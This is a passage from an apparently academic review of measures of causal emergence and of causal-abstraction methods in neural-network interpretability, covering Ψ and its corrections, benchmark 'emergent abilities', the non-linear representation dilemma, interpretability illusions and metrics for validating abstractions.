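*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) offers a definition of causal emergence that, in its simplest version, counts a higher-level property as emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no single part provides. The definition does not require a coarse-graining to outperform the complete lower level.

Their example is a row of random bits that tends to keep its parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd). If the parity stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step and the bits are otherwise random, the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. Any set that leaves out even one bit of the row provides none. Information that parts provide only in combination is called synergy, while information that several parts each provide separately is called redundancy.

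The number of terms in a full breakdown of this kind grows extremely fast with the number of parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore also use a simpler quantity:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later)

V is the higher-level property and each Xⱼ is a part. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence in this sense, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive. Since V is a (possibly noisy) function of the parts, all the parts together predict the future at least as well as V does. Ψ compares V with the parts one at a time, whereas a test of closure compares V with the whole lower level.

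Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can form persistent moving patterns. They set two such patterns on course to collide and used the types of pattern present as V. The mutual information between the types at the start and those 1,000 steps later was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58. They also found a positive Ψ in recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain, where V was the animal's wrist position as predicted from all the electrodes.

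Ψ can be positive even when the parts do not interact. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, studied particles that move at random along a line, with or without springs between neighbours. The particles' centre of mass predicts its own later position fairly well, but in a large group any single particle gives little information about it. Ψ is therefore positive even without springs, and adding weak springs lowers it. So the size of Ψ is a poor guide to how much collective organisation a system has.

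Liardi and colleagues suggest that "statistically autonomous" may be a better term for the centre of mass. The centre of mass is also closed, because knowing the particles' individual positions does not improve predictions of its future made from its own past, however strong the springs are.

Ψ can also miss emergence when parts share information. Suppose ten bits are always identical and never change, and V is their common value. V provides one bit of information about its own future, and so does each part, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. The correct amount of emergence is zero, since any one part predicts V's future as well as V does. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects such errors by adding back the redundancy that Ψ subtracts too many times, which is nine bits here.

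The correction changes some conclusions. Sas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds and used the centre of mass as V. When the birds had no tendency to avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation, and the average Ψ rose from −1.39 to 0.66 after the first correction. Across six schools of ten real fish, the average rose from −0.01 to 0.98. The corrected value depends on how redundancy is defined. The first correction can only increase Ψ, so the centre of mass of unconnected particles would still count as emergent.

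### Measuring emergence during training

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked Ψ while a small network learned to predict a changing input. The network had 500 units with fixed random connections, followed by a trained layer of ten units and a simple readout. The inputs came from chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations. For V, they used the three main dimensions along which the ten-unit layer's activity varied. They trained 20 sets of networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with 100 different settings of the fixed part in each set.

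Ψ fell for about the first ten epochs and then rose for the rest of training, completing half of the rise by about epoch 40. As a control, Rajpal and Goodman trained other networks on targets shuffled in time or taken from a different sequence. Ψ fell in these networks too, but did not recover. Over all of training, the net change in Ψ was about 115 nats higher in networks with the correct targets than in the controls (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The late rise therefore seems to depend on learning how the input changes over time.

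Even so, Ψ remained negative throughout, so no network met the criterion for emergence. Rajpal and Goodman expected this because the sum over 500 units counts shared information many times, even after a partial correction. They interpret only the changes in Ψ. Three variables could hardly gain 115 nats of information about their own next values, so most of the difference must come from the subtracted terms. The result is weaker evidence that the representation became causally autonomous than that learning made its future less attributable to single units.

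They also measured how much the learned representation revealed about the settings of the fixed part. On a scale where 1 means nothing detectable, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the rise occurring by about epoch 8. Networks with different lower-level settings came to encode the input's underlying variables to a similar degree, which is a form of multiple realisation. The controls reached about 0.85, so part of this convergence did not depend on learning the task.

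### Jumps in benchmark scores

Language model researchers often use "emergence" in another sense. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that a jump like this is not evidence of emergence as complex systems researchers use the term.

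Some jumps may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose each sum has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently. Then per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93% would make about 1%, 8% and 80% of answers fully correct. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study in which some abilities improved smoothly under more continuous measures, although other researchers doubt this holds generally.

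For Krakauer and colleagues, even a real jump would not settle whether a model shows emergence, because emergence does not have to be sudden. Fluid dynamics describes water by its bulk properties, without tracking each molecule, and this description counts as emergent whether or not anything changes abruptly. Krakauer and colleagues look for new coarse-grained variables that make microscopic detail unnecessary for prediction. For a language model, they want evidence of such variables inside the network and an account of the lower-level mechanisms that produce them.

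A benchmark score provides neither. A model could improve at addition by memorising more sums or by forming an internal variable for the carried digit, and its score could be the same either way. Likewise, the equality networks' perfect answers were consistent with three different algorithms.

Krakauer and colleagues find work by Guth and Ménard on image networks more persuasive. As such a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the weights changed qualitatively at the peak, which suggests that the network had begun to represent its inputs in a new way. The error curve alone is not evidence of emergence, because even linear regression can produce it.

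### What these measures add to closure

Hoel argues that a test of closure identifies valid higher-level descriptions but does not measure what they contribute. EI partly measures this contribution. It is zero for trivially closed processes, such as the constant description and pure noise. For an assistant that has agreed or refused to help, EI would measure how much that decision affects the next turn. If the probability of helping on that turn is 0.9 after agreement and 0.1 after refusal, EI is 0.53 bits. If both probabilities are 0.5, EI is zero. These figures are reliable only if how the assistant agreed or refused makes little further difference, so the researcher still has to test for closure.

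A higher level can be autonomous without gaining EI. A system with four states that always stays in its current state has an EI of 2 bits, and grouping the states into two pairs reduces it to 1 bit. But the pairs are closed, and predicting or setting the pair never requires the exact state. In Eberhardt and Lee's three-state example, by contrast, grouping raises EI slightly but the groups are not closed.

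*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) separates whether a grouping is admissible from whether it improves a chosen property. For systems that change over time, it links the levels by exact or approximate closure. Hoel's revised theory also discards groupings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the lower level before looking for gains. Liu and Zhang point out that different measures of emergence can rank the same system differently, so a claim that a network shows emergence has to specify the measure.

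Ψ can help researchers decide where to look for a higher-level variable. If V predicts its own future but individual neurons predict little of that future, a search through single neurons is likely to miss V, so researchers should search combinations of neurons instead, as in distributed alignment search.

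## Why almost any algorithm can be mapped onto a network

Distributed alignment search looks for a map that makes an algorithm match a network, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores the match. But if the map is flexible enough to make any algorithm match, we learn little about the network from a high score. Philosophers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

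### A rock that runs a program

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. We can therefore call its states during the first minute s₁, those during the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing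 the word processor WordStar.

If this is right, we learn nothing about a brain when we are told that it runs a certain program. Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, whereas an implementation also has to behave correctly in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is not on Putnam's list. The automaton may also have rules for states that never came up in those seven minutes, and the mapping gives these states no physical counterpart. Chalmers does not object to the strange "or" definitions, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

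These two requirements are easy to meet. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, meets both for every automaton without inputs. The clock makes the sequence dependable, and other settings of the dial correspond to the states that never occurred. He therefore turns to automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. This is less of a problem for neural networks because researchers can rerun a network and change its activations instead of relying on one recorded sequence.

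Constructive abstraction satisfies Chalmers's requirements because it covers interventions and gives each variable its own neurons. In trained networks, however, researchers usually re-code the activations with an alignment map first. Each variable then gets its own part of the re-coded activations, and a researcher who can choose any re-coding has a lot of control over what those parts are.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

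Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The match is perfect for every swap of values that come from real inputs. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
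2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Someone who sets the activations of any one layer can get every possible answer out of the rest of the network.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
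5. The network answers every input correctly.

We can see why the theorem holds from a network that performs the hierarchical equality task on inputs of 0s and 1s. We can number the sixteen possible inputs from 1 to 16. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, V, and we want to find V in a layer whose activations are different for each input. We can re-code the layer so that each new coordinate alone identifies the input. With two coordinates, input 7 becomes (7, 7) and input 12 becomes (12, 12). We match V with the first coordinate by looking up the value the algorithm gives V for that input, and leave the second coordinate spare.

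Now we swap V from input 12 into the run on input 7, which gives (12, 7). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it represents. The two numbers determine which answer the algorithm gives after the swap. If the answer is yes, we choose unused activations that make the rest of the network answer yes, which exist by assumption 3, and let (12, 7) represent them. Once we do this for all 240 pairs of different inputs, each swap produces the predicted answer. In the other 16 pairs, such as (7, 7), the swap changes nothing, and the network answers correctly by assumption 5. The general proof repeats this process layer by layer. It treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, so there are always unused ones left.

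This construction works regardless of how the network arrives at its answers. The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers to 240 swaps, and the network only has to be able to output yes and no. The result is a gerrymandered abstraction, meaning a high-level description that fits only because someone contrived the mapping. It still meets Chalmers's requirements, at least formally, because V has its own coordinate and swapping it has the correct effects. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

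The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so nobody can use it to find a word processor inside a chess program. Its second assumption also fails for some networks, including the handwritten equality network. That network's first hidden layer keeps only the differences within each pair, so it has the same activations for (0, 0, 1, 1) as for (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose we test the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, with (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source. The algorithm predicts that swapping this variable will change the answer from yes to no. But the activations are identical, so the swap can't change the network's answer under any map. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost always satisfy the second assumption before training, when their weights are random, and they think it approximately holds in practice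 after training.

### What flexible maps achieved in experiments

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists, but not that a search could find it from a limited number of examples. To test whether a search could, they repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of map. The first used the neurons as they were, the second was linear (like the rotations in the original experiment), and the third was a separate, invertible neural network that could re-code the activations non-linearly. They scored the maps on swaps not used to train them.

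With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original experiment. Both fitted almost perfectly in every layer when the maps were non-linear. So the conclusion that the comparisons can be found in the first layer but not in the third holds only for linear maps.

The algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than guessing. The theorem implies that some map would do better, and Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small to express it, because the activations seemed to contain the first object's identity. Geiger and colleagues write that such maps could not be learned even with multi-layer invertible networks, but this is true only of this algorithm, since the search succeeded for the other two.

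Sutter and colleagues then tested untrained networks. With the most complex map, the algorithm that compares both pairs reached an IIA of over 80% in a small network with random weights, even though such a network cannot do the task.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt mentions two friends, Juana and Kristi, who came across a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which should be followed by "Juana". The algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Of the trained models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, including the 31 million and 70 million parameter models that had not learned the task. The fit was perfect for models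 with random weights and somewhat worse for the two small trained models.

The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. This suggests that a linear map depends more on what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task too.

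The theorem does not cover the untrained networks or the two small trained models, because they break the fifth assumption. The lookup table suggests how an algorithm can fit them anyway. Suppose a random network gets 8 of the 16 equality inputs right by luck. The table can supply the right answer for all 240 swaps between different inputs, and the network gets 8 of the remaining 16 right, so IIA is 248 out of 256, or 97%. The maps in the experiments were much smaller than a full table, and they worked on new swaps, so they must have captured some regularity in the task. They can't have captured the network's solution, because the network had no solution. So a high score under a flexible map is not even evidence that the network can do the task.

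### Many explanations for one small network

A researcher can avoid lookup tables by allowing only simple maps, but several explanations may still fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks for "x or y" and for "x and y", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another checks for "x without y" and "y without x", and outputs 1 if either is true.

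The researchers first removed neurons and connections and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that still computed XOR by themselves. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then started instead with two algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms reached perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways to match them with the neurons.

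As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, which leaves few distinct swaps for telling algorithms apart. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But richer data did not remove the problem. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

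How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The paper considers the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it supports prediction and control, even if other explanations do too. All the algorithms with perfect IIA predict the same outputs for the tested swaps, so for those swaps a researcher can use whichever is most convenient. But the algorithms may predict different outputs for untested inputs or interventions, and then the researcher needs a reason to trust one over the others. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

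### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

A simple linear map can also give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also varies with x, but its weight is 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

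Suppose we swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the second doesn't differ. The swap spreads this difference over both units and raises each by 2, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the input. The third unit, which actually carries x, hasn't changed, even though the result makes it look as though we have found where the network stores x.

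Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of identifying the indirect object. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in one MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons). Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs so far. For each swap, they measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

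| Swapped activations | Fall in preference for the right name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

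The direction in the MLP layer had a substantial effect on the model's preference, even though swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so the method can find variables that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations cannot affect the layer's output.

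Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and they think a good method should be able to discover this fact about the network's geometry. They also think a swap that produces the wrong name only 4.2% of the time has found nothing, since they often get much higher scores in their own studies, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by noting that several components often share a task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

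Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the check rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third unit carries x, yet removing the disconnected part from its direction leaves only 20% of its effect. However, they don't rescale the remaining direction to its original length, although the formula for a swap requires it. With rescaling, the third unit and the misleading direction both keep their full effect, while without it the misleading direction keeps 40%, more than the third unit's 20%. Either way, the check fails to separate the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

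The result for GPT-2 Small has support beyond this check. Swapping the whole layer, which includes the chosen direction, had almost no effect, so the direction is unlikely to carry the order of the names in ordinary runs. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping the direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. A learned direction that outperforms the whole state is therefore not always an illusion, although the gap in the MLP layer is far wider. The paper also notes that a swap can activate a dormant pathway even when the change it makes is no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs, so checking the size of the change would not reveal the problem.

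### Control in principle

Geiger and colleagues accept what Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm even if only a very complicated map connects the two, because the map makes control possible in principle. For every change to the algorithm's variables, the map specifies a change to the network that has the predicted result. These changes are also modular, so a person can set one variable without disturbing the others.

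But Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation explains what the network does. People usually want to predict unobserved behaviour, including behaviour after further training, on tasks that nobody has fully defined. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does this by comparing the objects in each pair, we can expect success with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. For this kind of prediction, they argue, the algorithm's variables have to correspond to something native to the way the system works, so that the system treats new inputs the same way as old ones. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

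Separating implementation from explanation is consistent, but a gerrymandered map provides very little useful control. The third assumption implies that anyone who can set a layer's activations can already produce any answer. The lookup table only adds a list of which answer to produce after each swap, and that list comes from the algorithm. A rival algorithm with a different table would provide just as much control over the same network.

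Such an algorithm also lacks causal autonomy in any useful sense, because nobody can apply it without the map. The lower-level detail is still needed, but it is now stored in the table, which has 240 entries for 16 inputs and would have 65,280 for 256. A rotation stays the same size regardless of the number of inputs.

One experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows the difference in practice. Their algorithm for indirect object identification depends on the order of the names, not on which names they are, so it should work equally well for any two names. But when they trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low, so the map provided control over the task only for the names it was trained on.

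## Tests that separate useful abstractions from gerrymandered ones

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone can't separate useful abstractions from gerrymandered ones, because a lookup table that maps the network to an algorithm can give perfect IIA even if the network doesn't use that algorithm. Possible ways to separate them include limits on the map, comparisons with random networks, tests of the parts that the description leaves out, and tests on new inputs or after further training. Each excludes some contrived maps, but most can also reject a good one.

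### Simple maps

Most interpretability researchers accept only linear maps, such as rotations. A common reason, mentioned by Geiger and colleagues, is that later parts of a network can probably easily use any information a linear map can extract. The criterion is easy to apply, since the researcher only has to restrict the search to linear maps.

However, this criterion can be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose size encoded its position, then added the vectors together. If the same symbol appeared twice, both positions shared one direction, so no rotation could separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained language model, but such variables may still exist. The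 criterion can also be too lenient. For example, a direction found with a linear map in GPT-2 Small changed the output through a dormant pathway.

Another option is to allow any map but penalize its complexity. Dennett (1991) gives a reason to do so in *Real Patterns*, where he argues that a pattern in data is real if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

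His example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. They all start from the same pattern of alternating black and white squares, with between 1% and 50% noise added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. At 1% noise, describing the squares and then listing the nine or so dots that differ takes far fewer. If the noise level is the chance that a dot has the wrong colour, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it needs all 900, so describing the squares saves nothing and the pattern is gone. A pattern can therefore be real even when a quarter of the dots depart from it.

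We can measure an abstraction the same way, by adding up the lengths of the algorithm, the map and the list of exceptions. In the equality task with 16 inputs, listing the yes-or-no results of the 240 swaps between different inputs takes 240 bits. A table with 240 yes-or-no entries is just as long, so it compresses nothing. A rotation of 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable numbers, which take 1,920 bits at 16 bits each. That is eight times as long as the list of results for 240 swaps, but only a tenth as long as the list for 19,200.

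This accounting can also favour a simple algorithm that is sometimes wrong about the network. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that fits the XNOR circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. A researcher could get a perfect fit by adding a special case to the circuit. But a researcher who keeps the simple circuit and records the exception can say that the network misrepresents that pair, which helps to explain its wrong answer.

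A penalty for complexity should count the work of computing the map as well as the length of its description. "For each swap, find activations that produce the algorithm's answer" is a short instruction that defines a contrived map, but following it means searching the network again for every swap. Researchers also have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy without the restriction to linear maps, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

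### Controls on random networks

A researcher can measure how much of a score comes from the map by repeating the search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. The kind of map, the amount of training data and the test on new swaps should stay the same. If the algorithm scores 95% in the trained network and 90% in the random one, the map probably accounts for most of the fit. Scores of 80% and 50% would be better evidence about the trained network, even though 80% is lower than 95%. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps fail this control on indirect object identification, because they also perfectly fit language models with random weights.

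Passing the random-network control is weaker evidence than failing it. A trained network contains information about the task that a map can exploit even where later layers ignore it. A random network may not contain the same information in an accessible form, so the comparison can make the map look better than it is. The control also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and both fail on the random one.

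Another useful test keeps the trained network but changes the algorithm. The researcher picks a rival algorithm that gives the same answers through different intermediate steps, then searches the network for it with the same kind of map. In the equality networks, the rival was the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map, so the other two algorithms' high scores did not come from a method that makes any algorithm fit.

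### Parts left out of the description

An explanation of a network usually covers a small part of it and treats the rest as irrelevant. Ordinary swaps do not test whether the rest is irrelevant, because they leave it running as usual. A direct test is to overwrite the left-out activations with random values and see whether any high-level variable changes. Interpretability researchers call this a test of faithfulness.

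*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* builds this test into a new metric and compares it with more than thirty others. This comparison requires systems whose correct explanation is already known. The paper cites an earlier study in which neuroscientists applied their standard methods to a simple microprocessor and failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties, even though they could observe everything in it.

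The benchmark has ten simulated systems:

- a gas, two models of spreading heat and a model of a magnet;
- a population of predators and prey, and a network of genes;
- a logic circuit, a transistor circuit and the MOS 6502 processor;
- a small transformer that the researchers compiled from a program for ranking tokens.

The researchers wrote a correct high-level model and a map for each system by hand, then made invalid versions by changing the model, the map or the conditions. Some of the metrics they tested compare outputs, responses to changed inputs, or the information in internal states. Others compare the effects of interventions, and only metrics of this kind reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones.

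The new metric is the causal abstraction error (CAE), which is the average failure of the commuting condition:

CAE = average over i of D( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) )

D measures the distance between the two results. The tester can start with a high-level intervention and pick a random realiser for it, or start with a low-level intervention and translate it upwards. The first method directly tests whether the choice of realiser matters. Some interventions change several variables at once, and some add noise to the variables that the high-level model leaves out, while changing nothing in the high-level model itself. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as final outputs.

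The researchers also planted six failures that are hard or impossible to see in ordinary runs. For each failure, they checked whether 100 runs of a metric gave significantly different scores for the valid and invalid explanations.

| Planted failure | IIA | CAE without the test of left-out parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resource that the explanation omits changes the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
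| A backup path affects the output only when two left-out variables differ | missed | missed | caught |
| An intermediate value is wrong, and a later step compensates | missed | caught | caught |
| The explanation says that m causes y, but x causes both | caught | caught | caught |
| A threshold is wrong only for a value that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| The explanation says that x causes y directly, but it does so through m | missed | caught | caught |

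The compensating error shows why we should compare intermediate variables. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Both give 2x + 3. If we copy m from a run with another input, the system and the explanation both give the right output for that other input, so IIA is perfect. We can detect the mistake only by comparing the values of m directly.

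IIA's results for the last two failures are surprising. In the last one, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 without using m. If the base has x = 0 and the source has x = 1, copying m from the source gives y = 5 in the system, but the explanation predicts y = 2, so an ordinary swap should catch the error. The wrong threshold matters only for a value that no input produces, so ordinary swaps should miss it. These two results seem to depend on how the researchers implemented IIA, but it catches two of the six failures either way.

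CAE's perfect record is less impressive because the same researchers designed the metric and planted the failures. Of the ten systems, only the logic circuit and the gene network have left-out variables, so the test of left-out parts does not apply to the other eight. The evidence for this test comes mainly from the first two planted failures, where it is clear. For the hidden resource, the error was near zero without the test and near one with it. With the wrong threshold, however, noise in the left-out variables sometimes raised the valid explanation's error too, making it harder to distinguish from the invalid one.

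### How many interventions are enough

About 30 interventions were usually enough to detect an invalid explanation, though the gas needed more because its measurements varied a lot. For the transformer that ranks tokens, the invalid explanation gave the first token the highest rank whenever its true rank was the lowest. This happens in a fraction 1/ℓ of random sequences of length ℓ, and a 95% chance of detecting the error required about 2.5ℓ interventions. The number needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the transformer.

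If an error shows up in a fraction p of cases, detecting it takes on the order of 1/p random interventions. With 30 interventions, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 96% if the error affects 10% of cases, but only 26% if it affects 1%. A 95% chance of detecting the rarer error takes about 300. Thirty random interventions are therefore weak evidence about rare failures, and someone worried about a rare type of request should test that type on purpose.

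CAE can also be bounded when descriptions are stacked, such as when one groups activations into features and another groups those features into steps of an algorithm. With a suitable distance measure and matching sets of interventions, the error of the combined description is at most the sum of the two separate errors.

The researchers acknowledge that CAE cannot by itself rule out a gerrymandered map, one made complex enough to pass. They name three features that make this harder: each low-level variable belongs to at most one high-level variable, the metric tests the parts the map leaves out, and it changes several variables together. But they wrote the benchmark's maps by hand instead of searching for them. The benchmark is good evidence that CAE can judge a given map, but a search free to use any map to minimise CAE could still end up with a lookup table.

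### Inputs not used to build the map

A natural way to check whether a map is a lookup table is to test it on new inputs, for which a lookup table has no entries. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones, as the unfamiliar names did in Sutter and colleagues' experiment.

A stricter version of the test is whether an internal variable helps predict when the model will succeed or fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks separately whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) on familiar inputs to locate variables for these checks in the model.

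They then used a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly. They ran the model on the new question and copied the variable's value from that run into runs on several questions the model had answered correctly. If the results matched the algorithm's predictions, they inferred that the model was treating the new question in the usual way and would probably answer it correctly.

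Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares four methods on the price task, first with familiar questions and then with a different currency format, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

| Method of prediction | Familiar format | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
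| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the causal variable | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Both classifiers outperformed counterfactual simulation on familiar questions. When the format changed, they lost most of their advantage over guessing, while counterfactual simulation lost little. The performance of the classifier on the causal variable also fell sharply, so locating that variable was not enough in this task. Using the variable's value in other runs was more informative.

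Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with two unfamiliar variations. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It did worse when the researchers knew little about the model's algorithm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it scored 0.79 on familiar questions, against 0.81 for the model's confidence. The researchers suggest that law and algebra questions share little except their format, so the algorithm they used covered only a small part of how the model answers.

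A high IIA did not guarantee good predictions either. AUC generally rose with IIA, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between candidate locations with similar IIA by how well they predict correctness.

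These results support the view that an abstraction can guide expectations about new inputs. They are less informative about which maps to allow, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and did not compare them with flexible ones. A failure on new inputs does not always count against the abstraction, because a model may use one algorithm for familiar questions and another for strange ones. The description is then correct but covers fewer inputs than the researcher hoped.

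### Further training

Developers often continue to train a model after researchers have studied it, so a description may need to stay accurate when the weights change. Geiger and colleagues argue that predicting the effects of training requires some understanding of how the network learns, as well as a mapping from the network to an algorithm. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment that tests it.

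To apply this criterion, a researcher could train the network further, measure IIA again with the original map, then fit a new map of the same kind and compare the two. If the original map still works, the description still holds and people can still use the map to find the variables and steer the model. If only the new map works, the network may be running the same algorithm in different coordinates. People can then still use the description to predict behaviour, but they have to find the variables again before they can steer the model. If neither map works, the network has probably stopped using the algorithm, or encodes it in a way that this kind of map can't capture.

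The result depends heavily on the training. A few small updates may leave the activations almost unchanged, so that even a bad map survives. Extensive training on a new task may replace an algorithm that the network used. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes start by memorising answers and gradually switch to a general method, and a correct description of the early network would not survive that switch. A description that fails this test no longer fits the network, but it may have been accurate before the training.

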